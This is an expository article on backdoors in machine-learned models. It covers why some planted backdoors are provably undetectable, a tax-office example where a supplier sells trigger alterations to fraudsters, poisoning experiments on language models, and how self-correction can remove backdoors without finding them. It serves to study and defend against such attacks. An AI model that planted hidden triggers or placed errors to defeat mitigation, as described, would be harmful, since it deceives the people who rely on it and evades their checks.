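# Removing backdoors from learned functions without detecting them

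## Backdoors in learned functions and why searching for them can fail

A backdoor in a machine-learned model is a flaw that someone put there on purpose. The model works well on nearly all ordinary inputs but gives wrong answers on inputs that matter to whoever planted the flaw. Training a model takes data, computing power and expertise, so many organisations, such as banks and tax offices, buy models from specialists and then have to decide how far to trust them. In 2022 a group of cryptographers proved that no practical inspection of a model can detect certain backdoors. A small body of theory has since developed around a defence that does not rely on detection, which is to treat every model in a way that would neutralise a backdoor if it had one.

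### Models, errors and what a buyer can check

In the theory, a model is a function that takes an input x (a tax return, an image, a string of bits) and returns a label y ("fraud" or "honest", or a number). Most of the results don't depend on whether a neural network or a lookup table computes the function.

Behind the labels there is a true rule, the *target function*. Nature sets it, the supplier of the model has no say in it, and real labels follow it exactly or nearly. The *population distribution* is the distribution from which real inputs and their labels come. For a tax office this means the returns that people actually file, each paired with the fact of whether it was fraudulent. The *population loss* of a model f is its average error on that distribution. With yes-or-no labels it is

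L(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y],

the chance that f mislabels a random return, so a model with 90% accuracy has a loss of 0.1. For numerical labels the usual measure is the average squared difference between f(x) and y.

The buyer (the *defender*, in security vocabulary) can get information from queries and trusted samples. In a *query*, the defender chooses an input and gets the supplied model's output. A *trusted sample* is a correctly drawn input with its label, which the defender obtained independently of the supplier. Queries take little effort, but they show only what the model outputs, which may be wrong. Trusted samples give the right answer, but their inputs are drawn at random and somebody has to pay for the labels, for instance by auditing the return. A defender who can only query the model has *black-box* access to it. A defender with *white-box* access also has the model's full description,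 including every weight if it is a neural network.

Accuracy is easy to check. Estimating the loss to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trusted samples, regardless of the number of possible inputs. By a standard bound, about 740 samples are enough to estimate the loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. So a supplier will have trouble passing off an inaccurate model as an accurate one. But the loss is an average, so it can be low even when the model is badly wrong on a small fraction of inputs.

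Suppose a model's input is 20 bits long and all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs are equally likely. A model with 99.9% accuracy can be wrong on any 1,048 of them. An honest supplier leaves the location of these errors to training, but a dishonest one can choose it. With yes-or-no labels, the number of different models with exactly this many errors, and so the same accuracy, has roughly 3,600 digits.

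Spot checks work poorly here. Suppose the supplier cares about only one of the million inputs. A defender with 10,000 trusted samples has slightly less than a 1% chance of drawing it. Those samples will probably reveal about ten of the model's other errors, but an honest model with 99.9% accuracy would also make about ten. The defender could query the model on all million inputs, but wouldn't have a full set of correct answers to compare with the model's. With 300-bit inputs, there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe, so the defender couldn't even query them all.

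Correct labels on some inputs can help predict the label on another, but how much they help depends on what kind of function the target might be. Learning theorists measure the richness of a class of functions by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that split the plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3, because they can label three points (not all in a row) in every way but cannot do this for any set of four. The class of all yes-or-no functions on 20 bits has VC dimension 1,048,576, and someone who knew every label but one would still know nothing about the last. The number of trusted samples that a learner needs to reach loss ε grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by ε. This need for trusted data is one reason that people buy models, and that training their own is a poor solution to the problem of backdoors.

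### The tax office and its supplier

The running example in this literature comes from *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). The IRS, the US federal tax authority, wants a model to screen tax returns. Human auditors will examine the returns the model flags as possible fraud, and the rest will go through without further examination. The IRS lacks the expertise to build the model, so it hires a company named Eve, which delivers one with 90% accuracy.

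Eve chose this model carefully. It might contain secret lists, so that returns from favoured people always pass and returns from disfavoured people very probably go to an auditor. Or every possible return might have a small secret alteration that makes it pass, such as changing the address from "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." Only Eve has the key needed to find the right alteration for a given return, and she sells this service to tax evaders.

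The second version is worse because any tax cheat in the country can pay Eve to get through. It also leaves less evidence in the statistics. A *trigger* is an input, or a change to an input, on which the backdoored behaviour appears. In the first version, the triggers are the cases of people on Eve's lists, who do file returns, so these cases sometimes appear in the population. In the second, they are doctored addresses, which may hardly ever occur unless Eve has sold one. If so, the backdoor does not change the loss that the IRS measures before deployment.

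Both versions fit one definition. Given a tolerable loss ε₀, say 0.1, a *backdoor* is a deliberate choice, from the many functions with loss at most ε₀, of one that misbehaves on inputs the attacker cares about. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues maintain that this reasonably captures every present and future backdoor attack. The definition is broad because it doesn't restrict how the supplier makes the choice, but it does assume that the supplier can't influence the population distribution. If the supplier could also corrupt the trusted samples used to measure loss, a low measured loss would mean little.

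Under this definition, whether a function is backdoored depends on more than the function itself, because an honest training run could in principle produce the same function by chance. An inspector who asks whether a model contains a backdoor is therefore asking partly about the supplier's intentions, which are hard to infer from the model's weights.

### What "undetectable" means

The inspector would do better to ask whether the supplied model looks like one that honest training would have produced. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes this question precise. The paper's backdoors resemble the doctored addresses because anyone who holds a secret key can flip the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

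The comparison starts from some honest training procedure. Training uses random numbers, so running the procedure twice gives two different models, and honest training as a whole corresponds to a probability distribution over models. A dishonest supplier's procedure corresponds to another distribution. Now imagine a test that receives a model from one of the two and outputs 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is the gap

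|Pr[output 1 on an honest model] − Pr[output 1 on a backdoored model]|.

A test that always outputs 1 has advantage zero, as does one that flips a coin. The backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient test has a negligible advantage.

A test is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Here n is the *security parameter*, a number the supplier can increase to make the secret harder to find. A probability is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. At n = 100, 2⁻ⁿ is a little under 10⁻³⁰, so a defender who repeated a test with that advantage a million times would still have almost no advantage.

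The definition is strong because it covers every efficient test. Measuring accuracy on trusted samples is an efficient test, so an undetectably backdoored model must be practically as accurate as an honestly trained one. Any scanner that runs in reasonable time is also an efficient test, even if nobody has invented it yet. Earlier work mostly called a backdoor "undetectable" if it evaded the detectors that existed at the time. Newer detectors would then catch it, and the cycle would repeat.

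### What the 2022 paper proved

If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient test can detect with black-box access, that is, by querying the model. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of cryptography requires at least that such functions exist. The construction also has two properties beyond those in the definition. Without the key, even someone who reads the full description of the backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original, and seeing examples of doctored inputs does not help an observer make new ones. However, the theorem does not rule out that someone reading the description might notice that the model contains something suspicious.

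The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) lists that question as still open after the autumn's run of AI results in the field. But the assumption is about as mild as cryptographic assumptions get, and if it were false, the consequences would be more serious than backdoored classifiers.

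The white-box results are stronger but much narrower. They cover two learning methods, both of which produce networks with a single hidden layer. One method is random Fourier features, in which the hidden layer computes cosine waves of the input with random frequencies, and training adjusts only a linear rule on top. For this method, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can leave a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The other method uses random ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For this method, their proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of otherwise random data. They connect sparse PCA to the planted clique problem,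 the problem of finding a group of mutually linked points hidden in a random network.

In the Fourier case, it would not be enough for the buyer to prescribe the training algorithm and data and verify that the supplier used both. The theorem still applies unless the buyer also checks the random numbers used in training.

The doctored inputs can stay very close to the originals. In the Fourier case, the alteration affects about d^ε of an input's d coordinates, for any ε > 0 the supplier chooses. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.25, that is about 32, ignoring constants. Ordinary classifiers have weak spots of this general kind even without tampering. These are called adversarial examples, and anyone may find them by chance, but the theory that explains why they are unavoidable places them at a distance of around √d, which is 1,000 for the same input.

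The 2022 theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, including quantum ones. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and the problems involve finding the shortest, or approximately the shortest, steps between those points. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its unreleased models, that solves some problems on structured lattices faster than any known method once the keys are very large. Structured lattices have extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient. In its statement, reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company says the result gives it less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*,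 which summarises an assessment by outside cryptographers, the company found no new attack on unstructured lattices. The theorem's assumption therefore still stands, because it only requires the problems to be hard on lattices in general, structured or not. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote both the 2022 and the 2024 paper, says in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

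Single-hidden-layer networks are much simpler than the models that companies sell, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, and other papers from the same year extend results of this general kind to deep networks. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key-holder's own. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives its owner less exclusive power than Eve's plan requires.

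### How far the bad news reaches

These theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but a careless attacker may well leave one that an existing scanner finds. Detectability also depends a good deal on what the attacker controls.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. Kaneko argues that if training on m labelled examples builds the rule into the model, then the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples. A defender who has m labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers can run the same procedure and get an approximate copy of the rule. It also follows that an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to implant a rule that is too hard for any efficient learner. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion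 parameters were consistent with this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This result is somewhat reassuring for a company that trains its own model on data of doubtful origin. But the company must first obtain labelled triggers, which may be the difficult part, and the result covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The result is less useful to the IRS because Kaneko's argument does not apply to Eve, who supplies a finished model and can shape its weights by means other than labels.

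The buyer could instead try to prevent the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss having the supplier prove cryptographically that the training was honest. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training alone. A more serious problem is that the approach suits a buyer who knows exactly which computation to order and only lacks the machines, whereas the IRS is paying Eve for her expertise and has no agreed procedure to hold her to. The same paper analyses a defence that averages the model's answers over slightly disturbed copies of the input, which helps only against small enough alterations.

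### Washing hands

The undetectability theorems rule out sorting supplied models into honest and backdoored ones, but a tax office that wants correct answers may not need to sort them. One co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, offered a comparison with washing one's hands. People can't see germs, but they wash without checking because washing removes any that are present and is otherwise harmless. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, uses the same comparison to argue that a client who cannot detect a backdoor still has defences. The client can process every received model in a standard way, whatever its origin, while keeping the result accurate.

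The comparison with soap makes the idea plausible but doesn't explain how it could work. Soap acts on something that germs have and hands lack. Under the wide definition above, backdoored functions need share only a low population loss, which honest models also have. A removal method therefore has to rely on something besides the supplied model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rely on properties of the target function, which the attacker cannot change. They use *random self-reducibility*, an idea from the 1980s. For some functions, the value at any one point can be computed from the values at random points. A model of such a function that is right almost everywhere still contains the information needed to correct it at the inputs where the supplier made it wrong. They ask which target functions allow this, and whether a defender can exploit it with fewer resources than training a new model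 would take.

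## What it means to remove a backdoor without finding it

A tax office that distrusts Eve's model could want several things from a defence. The 2022 theorems rule out only one of them, so it matters what "removal" means.

### Four different tasks

Most scanners try to decide whether a model is backdoored, given the model but no particular input. Undetectable backdoors defeat this approach by definition. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the problem to standard image classifiers. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the paper's backdoored networks from clean ones, even with access to every parameter. The paper recommends work on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did in 2022.

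Flagging a trigger when it arrives is a different task, because the defender has a specific input to examine. The IRS might not know whether Eve's model is sound in general, but it could still hold back a return that triggers a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between an attacker and a defender.

With yes-or-no labels, flagging triggers is equivalent to recovering the label that the original, clean function gave. A defender who knows that label can spot a trigger by comparing the label with the model's answer, and a defender who knows whether the attacker changed the answer can recover the label by keeping or flipping the answer. Christiano and colleagues assume that the original function is always right, so in their setting the defender has to find the true label of the input.

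Producing safe predictions is less ambitious. The defender wants predictions that are usually right and that Eve could not influence, but may never learn what set the backdoor off. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) formally defines detection and mitigation separately for adversarial inputs.

The difficulty with safe predictions is that they come from Eve's model, so it isn't obvious what "no way to influence" could mean.

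### The definition of secure mitigation

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a *mitigator* as an efficient algorithm that can query the supplied model f and draw trusted samples, and that uses these to produce predictions. It also receives a security parameter s, which the defender can raise to make failures rarer. (In the definition of undetectability the security parameter was n. From here on, n is the size of the input.) The definition amounts to five steps, in this order:

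1. The defender settles on a mitigator. Eve may know exactly how it works.
2. Nature settles the population distribution D. It belongs to a family that the defender has specified, such as populations whose labels nearly follow a linear rule.
3. D determines a *canonical* distribution of models, G_D, which may consist of just one model.
4. Eve chooses f, which can be any function with a loss of at most ε₀.
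5. The mitigator runs on f with fresh random numbers and any trusted samples it needs, and its output is a model g.

The mitigator is secure if the distribution of g is practically the same as G_D, and accurate if g has a loss of at most ε₁. Both conditions allow for a failure μ(s) that is negligible in s:

distance(distribution of g, G_D) ≤ μ(s) and Pr[L(g) > ε₁] ≤ μ(s).

The threshold ε₁ can be higher than ε₀, so mitigation may cost some accuracy.

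The definition works only if the canonical distribution G_D is fixed before Eve chooses her model f. If the defender could instead name a different canonical model for each f, a mitigator that returned Eve's model unchanged would pass, because the defender could declare that model canonical. With G_D fixed first, the same G_D has to serve for every model Eve might supply. For any two sufficiently accurate models, the mitigator's output distributions are each within μ(s) of G_D, so by the triangle inequality they are within 2μ(s) of each other. Eve's choice between the two therefore has almost no effect on what the tax office ends up using.

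The definition also does not limit Eve's computing power. Security must hold for every function with low loss, including functions that no efficient algorithm could find. The definition therefore covers backdoors like those of Bogdanov and colleagues, which no test can detect however long it runs.

The lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann express the same idea with a *simulator*, a standard device in cryptography, which here is an imaginary algorithm that has access to the population distribution but not to the supplied model. For every input, the mitigator's answer must have almost the same distribution as the simulator's. If an algorithm with no access to Eve's model could have produced the same answer, the answer can't depend on anything she hid there. The simulator may be far too slow to run in practice, and if it were fast, the IRS could run it and wouldn't need Eve.

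The canonical distribution should be one from which the user would gladly take a model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give two examples: the output of an honest training algorithm, and a uniformly random choice among all models with a loss of at most ε₁. Suppose a model is chosen in the second way, with yes-or-no labels, 20-bit inputs that are all equally likely, and ε₁ = 0.1. Nearly all the models that meet this threshold are wrong on close to 10% of inputs, and every input is equally likely to be among the errors. A fraudster who has paid Eve therefore has about a 10% chance of getting through, the same as one who hasn't.

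### Three mitigators that nobody would want

A mitigator that ignores the supplied model and calls every return honest is perfectly secure, because it outputs the same constant function whatever Eve does, and that function can serve as the canonical model. It would normally fail on accuracy, but if only 5% of returns were fraudulent, it would be right 95% of the time, which is better than Eve's model. The definition works with any loss function, so the IRS could avoid this problem by choosing a different one, for example one that counts a missed fraud as 20 times as bad as a needless audit.

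By contrast, a mitigator that returns Eve's model unchanged keeps all the model's accuracy but gives no security. Eve could supply either of two accurate models that differ on a single return, and the mitigator would output whichever she picked. No canonical distribution G_D works for both, because one that nearly always yields the first model cannot also nearly always yield the second.

Retraining from scratch is secure and accurate. The mitigator discards Eve's model and trains a new one on trusted samples, so the new model has exactly the same distribution as an honestly trained one. But retraining is not an option for the IRS, which hired Eve because it could not train a model itself.

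The formal definition in the 2024 paper allows retraining, because it only requires the mitigator to run in polynomial time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues separately require a useful mitigator to be significantly more efficient than learning a new model. Alam and Saalmann make this efficiency requirement a third condition of the definition itself, alongside closeness and accuracy.

Removing a backdoor can take fewer trusted samples than learning the function from scratch, less computing time, or both. For example, a defender needs on the order of n samples to learn a linear rule on n coordinates from scratch. The 2024 paper's basic mitigator for such rules uses no samples, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on n.

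The defender could draw trusted samples without Eve's help, so any saving has to come from the queries. These give mostly correct answers at inputs the defender chooses, and whether such answers are more useful than random examples depends on the target function.

### Whole models and single answers

A *global mitigator* outputs a whole clean model, so the IRS can then delete Eve's model. A *local mitigator* takes one input x* and outputs the label y* that a clean model would give it. Local mitigation can require much less work because it doesn't have to produce the rest of the clean model. But the defender has to repeat it for every prediction, usually querying the supplied model several times.

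Eve's model also has to stay in use. The guarantee applies to a fixed function f, so the IRS would need to run its own copy. If Eve hosted the model, she could change its answers as queries came in, and the definition would no longer apply.

Local and global mitigators also use randomness differently. A global mitigator draws its random numbers once, so the model it outputs gives consistent answers. A local mitigator draws new ones for each request, so a taxpayer who submits the same return twice might get two different results. The IRS could avoid this by storing one set of random numbers and reusing it, but someone who submitted many test returns might then find inputs on which that set works badly.

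### How close is close enough

The strictest measure of closeness in the 2024 paper is *total variation distance*. For two distributions P and Q it is

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|,

the largest gap (strictly, the supremum) over all events A. An event can be anything that may or may not be true of the model, such as "this particular return passes" or "more returns pass in Ohio than in Utah". If the distance is 0.001, no such event is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier under one distribution than under the other.

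The total variation distance between P and Q equals the advantage of the best possible test for telling them apart, with no limit on the test's running time. A total variation guarantee therefore requires a mitigated model to be nearly indistinguishable from a canonical one under any test. This is stronger than the undetectability Eve relies on, because her backdoor only has to escape efficient tests.

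With numerical labels the paper also uses a looser standard called *cutoff loss security*. Suppose the model predicts how many dollars each taxpayer has underpaid. The supplied model must be within δ₀ dollars of the true figure on all but a fraction ε of returns. For every input x*, including any that Eve picks, the mitigator's answer y* must then satisfy

Pr[|y* − g_D(x*)| ≥ δ₁] ≤ μ(s),

where g_D is the canonical model. The answers must also be accurate on average: on a random return, the chance of being off by δ₁ or more can be at most ε + μ(s).

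Suppose δ₁ is $100 and the IRS audits everyone with a predicted underpayment of $1,000 or more. If the canonical figure for one of Eve's clients is $1,050, any answer between $950 and $1,150 is acceptable, so Eve may be able to decide whether the client is audited. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can do this with their basic linear mitigator, which lets her fully control where the answer falls within the permitted range.

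We can also require the mitigator to be *unbiased*, meaning that the average of y* over the mitigator's randomness equals g_D(x*) for every input. Eve then can't shift the average, but she may still affect the spread. If the answer were $960 half the time and $1,140 the other half, the average would be $1,050, but her client would avoid the audit half the time.

The paper also shows how to trade accuracy for tighter security. In the tax example, the mitigator could add a random amount between $0 and $1,000 to its answer and then round down to a multiple of $1,000. If two answers less than $100 apart are shifted by the same random amount, they round to different figures only when a multiple of $1,000 falls between them, which happens with probability at most 10%. The final answer is therefore within a total variation distance of about 0.1 of a canonical answer rounded in the same way. But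 the guaranteed error on typical returns grows from $100 to $1,100. A distance of 0.01 would require rounding to multiples of $10,000.

### What the defender can check and what she has to assume

The definition assumes that the supplied model has low loss and that the population belongs to the specified family. The defender does not have to trust Eve, because she can check the model's loss on about 1/ε₀² trusted samples and reject the model if the loss is too high.

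The defender needs these samples even if the mitigator otherwise uses none. If the mitigator tolerates a loss of only ε₀ = 0.001, then 1/ε₀² is a million, and retraining might take fewer samples for a class with a small VC dimension. But a coarser check would usually be enough. By a standard bound, the defender can tell a loss below ε₀/2 from a loss above ε₀ with on the order of 1/ε₀ samples.

The population's structure is harder to check. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove security for labels that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few large Fourier coefficients. Their theorems also require the inputs to be uniformly distributed over a suitable set, such as all strings of n bits. They do not know of a general condition that is both necessary and sufficient for mitigation. A few trusted samples may sometimes be enough to test whether the population has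 the right structure, but in general they treat that structure as a security assumption, the only one they need.

If the assumption is false, the mitigated model might still score well on trusted samples while Eve controls it on the inputs she cares about, and nobody would notice. For some global mitigators it may be possible to prove that this can't happen, because a highly accurate output would imply that the population had the required structure. Otherwise the defender has to rely on prior knowledge of the problem, which should not come from Eve. Nobody has shown, for example, that tax fraud follows a rule of any of these kinds.

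### Trusting the output

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that users can trust a model derived from a suspect one if they accept that a model from the canonical distribution would be trustworthy and that the chosen measure of closeness covers everything they care about. If both are true, it doesn't matter that the mitigator started from Eve's model. The researchers compare this to *differential privacy*, a standard for analysing personal data that keeps the output nearly the same whether or not a given person's data is included. That person therefore has little reason to worry about sharing their data.

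The argument is valid, but accepting its premises requires judgement. As in the audit threshold example, a measure of closeness can look reasonable and still miss something that matters. The definition guarantees that the canonical distribution is independent of Eve's model, but not that it is fair or wise. If honest training on past audits would produce a model that treats some group of taxpayers unfairly, a mitigator with that canonical distribution will produce one too.

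The definition also doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular input. A canonical model with 90% accuracy mislabels one return in ten, and the mitigated model will make errors at about the same rate. Eve can't choose where these errors fall, but she may be able to find them. The canonical distribution depends only on the population, which she presumably knows well. If that distribution consists of a single model, she could in principle compute the model herself, look for fraudulent returns that it passes and sell the results. This would be harder if the IRS drew its model at random and kept it secret, although some errors may be common to most accurate models.

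The 2024 results for linear and polynomial rules are stronger in this respect. Their canonical model is the rule itself, so the mitigated answer is close to the target function's value at every input.

### Removing what nobody can detect

A defender who can compute a clean answer for any input can also compare it with the supplied model's answer and look for disagreements that might expose the backdoor. If the mitigator is efficient, this comparison is an efficient test, and the 2022 theorems imply that no efficient test can expose the backdoor.

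The comparison works on a given input. If one of Eve's clients files a doctored return, her model passes it, and a clean model will probably flag it. But without the key, the defender can't find such a return in advance, at least against the 2022 black-box construction. Suppose that triggers make up one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all inputs. A defender who had compared answers on a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding one.

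She would have found many other disagreements, because models without backdoors make mistakes too. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can be as high as the sum of their losses. If the supplied model and the clean model each have a loss of 10%, they may disagree on up to 200,000 of every million returns. A doctored return would be one more disagreement, and the comparison would not show that this error was deliberate. The two models might even agree on it, since the clean model could wrongly pass the same return.

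The mitigator gives its own answer on every return, so it doesn't need to know which disagreements Eve caused or why her model is wrong when it errs.

Undetectability doesn't cover a defender who has a confirmed trigger, because the tests in its definition receive only a model and no doctored inputs. In the 2022 Fourier construction, Eve adds the same secret key to every input she alters. An investigator who obtained both the original and altered versions of one input could subtract the original from the altered version to get the key, then try it on other inputs.

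## Recovering a correct answer from a function that is mostly correct

A mitigator has to produce a correct answer even on inputs where the supplied model is wrong. Cryptographers found a way to do this in the early 1980s while trying to show that certain problems are hard.

### From slightly better than guessing to nearly always right

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, used the problem of recognizing quadratic residues modulo N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. A number q is a *quadratic residue* modulo N if some square leaves the remainder q when divided by N. A quick test rules out half the candidates, and exactly half of those that pass are residues. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that no efficient method can distinguish these residues from the other numbers that pass without the primes.

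Suppose a program guesses correctly for 51% of the numbers that pass the quick test. It may be wrong about the particular q that its owner cares about, but the owner can disguise q by multiplying it by a random residue. This turns any residue into a random residue and any non-residue into a random non-residue. For N = 21, six numbers pass the test: 1, 4 and 16, which are residues, and 5, 17 and 20, which are not. Multiplying 5 by 1, 4 and 16 gives remainders of 5, 20 and 17, and multiplying 4 by the same numbers gives 4, 16 and 1.

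The owner multiplies q by many random squares and counts how often the program outputs "residue" on the products. For comparison, she also runs it on random squares alone, which are all residues. A program with 51% accuracy must output "residue" at least two percentage points more often on residues than on non-residues. With 100,000 products, the sampling error is about 0.16 points, so she can tell with near certainty whether any given q is a residue.

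Goldwasser and Micali used this to argue that their encryption scheme was secure. The scheme encrypts each bit of a message as a number that either is or isn't a quadratic residue. They showed that an eavesdropper who could guess the bits slightly better than chance could also decide every case of a problem they assumed to be intractable.

Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, calls a problem random self-reducible if an efficient randomised algorithm can turn any instance of it into a collection of random instances whose solutions efficiently yield the solution to the original. She traces the technique to four number-theoretic problems that cryptographers rely on, including factoring.

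In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld applied the same idea to software. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their work. Proving a program correct is nearly always far more complicated than writing it, and testing can't cover every input. But a *self-corrector* can use a program that is right on most inputs to compute the right answer on any given input, with high probability. The self-corrector treats the program as a black box, so it works equally well on a program that someone writes later for the same function.

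### Linear functions

Linear functions give the simplest self-corrector. The inputs must form a finite *group*, which is a set with an addition that can always be undone. The remainders 0 to 99 form a group if we add them and drop any hundreds, and so do strings of n bits if we add them position by position without carrying. A function f is linear if

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

for all x and r. Subtracting f(r) from both sides gives

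f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The defender wants f(x) but has only the supplied model, f̃. She draws r at random from the whole group, queries the model at x + r and at r, and subtracts.

She picks r uniformly at random, so her query at r is a uniformly random input. Her query at x + r is too, even if Eve chose x. For any element z of the group, exactly one r makes x + r equal to z, namely r = z − x. Since every r is equally likely, so is every z. The model is therefore wrong on each query, taken on its own, with probability ε, its overall error rate.

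The two queries always differ by x, so they are not independent, but the *union bound* doesn't require independence. It is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. One round therefore fails with probability at most 2ε.

Suppose the target function f multiplies by 7 and keeps the last two digits, so f(42) = 94. Eve's model is right everywhere except at 42, where it returns 0. To recover f(42), the defender draws r = 85 and queries the model at 42 + 85, which is 27 after dropping the hundred, and at 85. The model returns 89 and 95. Subtracting the second from the first gives −6, which is 94 in this arithmetic. Only two of the 100 possible values of r, 42 and 0, give a wrong answer, because each leads the defender to query the model at 42.

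A defender can repeat this with a fresh r each time and take the most common answer. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* cover the case where the model is wrong on at most one input in eight. A direct query at an input that Eve has corrupted always fails, while one round of self-correction fails at most 25% of the time. The chance that more than half the rounds fail is at most 3.4% with 11 rounds, 0.006% with 51, and about 3 in 100 million with 101.

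This procedure is a secure local mitigator, as defined in the previous section. The canonical model is the linear function itself, and the probability that the defender's answer differs from it shrinks exponentially as she adds rounds. She needs trusted samples only to check the model's loss. Learning the function would take many more calls, according to MIT's notes.

The real labels may follow the linear rule only approximately. If they depart from it on 2% of inputs and Eve's model has a loss of 5%, the model differs from the rule on at most 7% of inputs, so the defender can use 7% as ε.

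The union bound stops being useful at ε = 1/4, where a round could fail half the time. No method can overcome this limit for linear yes-or-no functions on bit strings, because two different ones disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A model that matches both functions where they agree, and matches each on half of the inputs where they disagree, is wrong on a quarter of all inputs whichever function is the target. No number of queries to the model could reveal which function is correct.

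### Testing for linearity

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired the self-corrector with a test that needs no labels. The test draws random x and y and checks whether f̃(x) + f̃(y) = f̃(x + y). MIT's notes prove that if this check fails for a fraction δ < 1/16 of pairs, then f̃ differs from some linear function on at most 2δ of inputs, which is below the 1/8 that the corrector tolerates.

A function can pass the check most of the time and still be far from every linear function. The notes give an example, due to Coppersmith, of a function that passes for seven out of nine pairs of inputs, although even the closest linear function disagrees with it on two thirds of inputs.

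The test alone would not protect the tax office, because Eve could supply a function that is perfectly linear but wrong. But a model that passes the test and also does well on trusted samples is close to both a linear function and the real labels, so the labels must be fairly close to that linear function. The defender can therefore check the assumption about the population's structure for linear rules over a finite group, provided that real inputs are uniformly distributed over the group.

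### What the argument requires

Nothing in the reasoning above depends on linearity except the starting equation. Warmbrand describes the general version: the corrector computes f(x) from x, some random points a₁, …, a_k and the values of f at those points. Three conditions make this work against a model that Eve has chosen:

1. **An identity.** An equation must link the wanted value to values at other inputs, and it must be easier to use than computing f directly.
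2. **Ordinary-looking queries.** Each query, considered on its own, must have the same distribution as real inputs, whatever x is.
3. **A low enough error rate.** With k queries per round, kε must be below 1/2, so that the union bound leaves a majority of rounds correct on average.

The identity is the hardest part to find. Nobody has proposed an equation that computes the fraud label of one tax return from the labels of other, randomly chosen returns. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful way.

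The query condition is there because the defender knows the model's error rate only on real inputs. If the queries follow a different distribution, Eve can put her errors on inputs that are likely to be queried but rare in real data, which barely lowers the model's accuracy. Smoothing methods have this weakness because they query points close to x, and Eve can corrupt the whole neighbourhood. Small departures from the population distribution are tolerable. If no input is more than twice as likely to be a query as it is to be a real input, the error rate on queries is at most 2ε. But if some inputs are 10,000 times as likely to be queries, the bound becomes 10,000ε, which is useless.

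### The faulty calculator

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues introduce the idea of self-correction with a program P that should add and subtract modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user draws a random u and computes

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

This works because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. The lecture recorded in Alam and Saalmann's notes uses the sum 595 + 1431. With n = 10,000 and u = 4120, a correct program gives 595 + 4120 = 4715, then 1431 − 4120 = 7311 (after adding 10,000), and then 4715 + 7311 = 2026 (after subtracting 10,000).

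A round makes three calls, and all three are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. A single round therefore fails about 39% of the time, compared with 15% for querying P directly for the sum. Repeating the round with different values of u reduces the error, and the majority answer over 101 rounds is wrong only about 1% of the time. Repeating the direct query would not help, because P would return the same answer each time.

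This calculation relies on the errors falling at random. An attacker who places them deliberately can defeat the procedure with far fewer errors. Whatever u is, the last call in a correct round adds two numbers whose sum is 2026. There are only 10,000 such pairs, one for each possible first number. Suppose Eve's calculator returns 0 for all of them and is otherwise perfect. It has 200 million possible inputs, counting both additions and subtractions, so it is 99.995% accurate. But every round of the procedure returns 0 for 595 + 1431, so the vote also gives 0.

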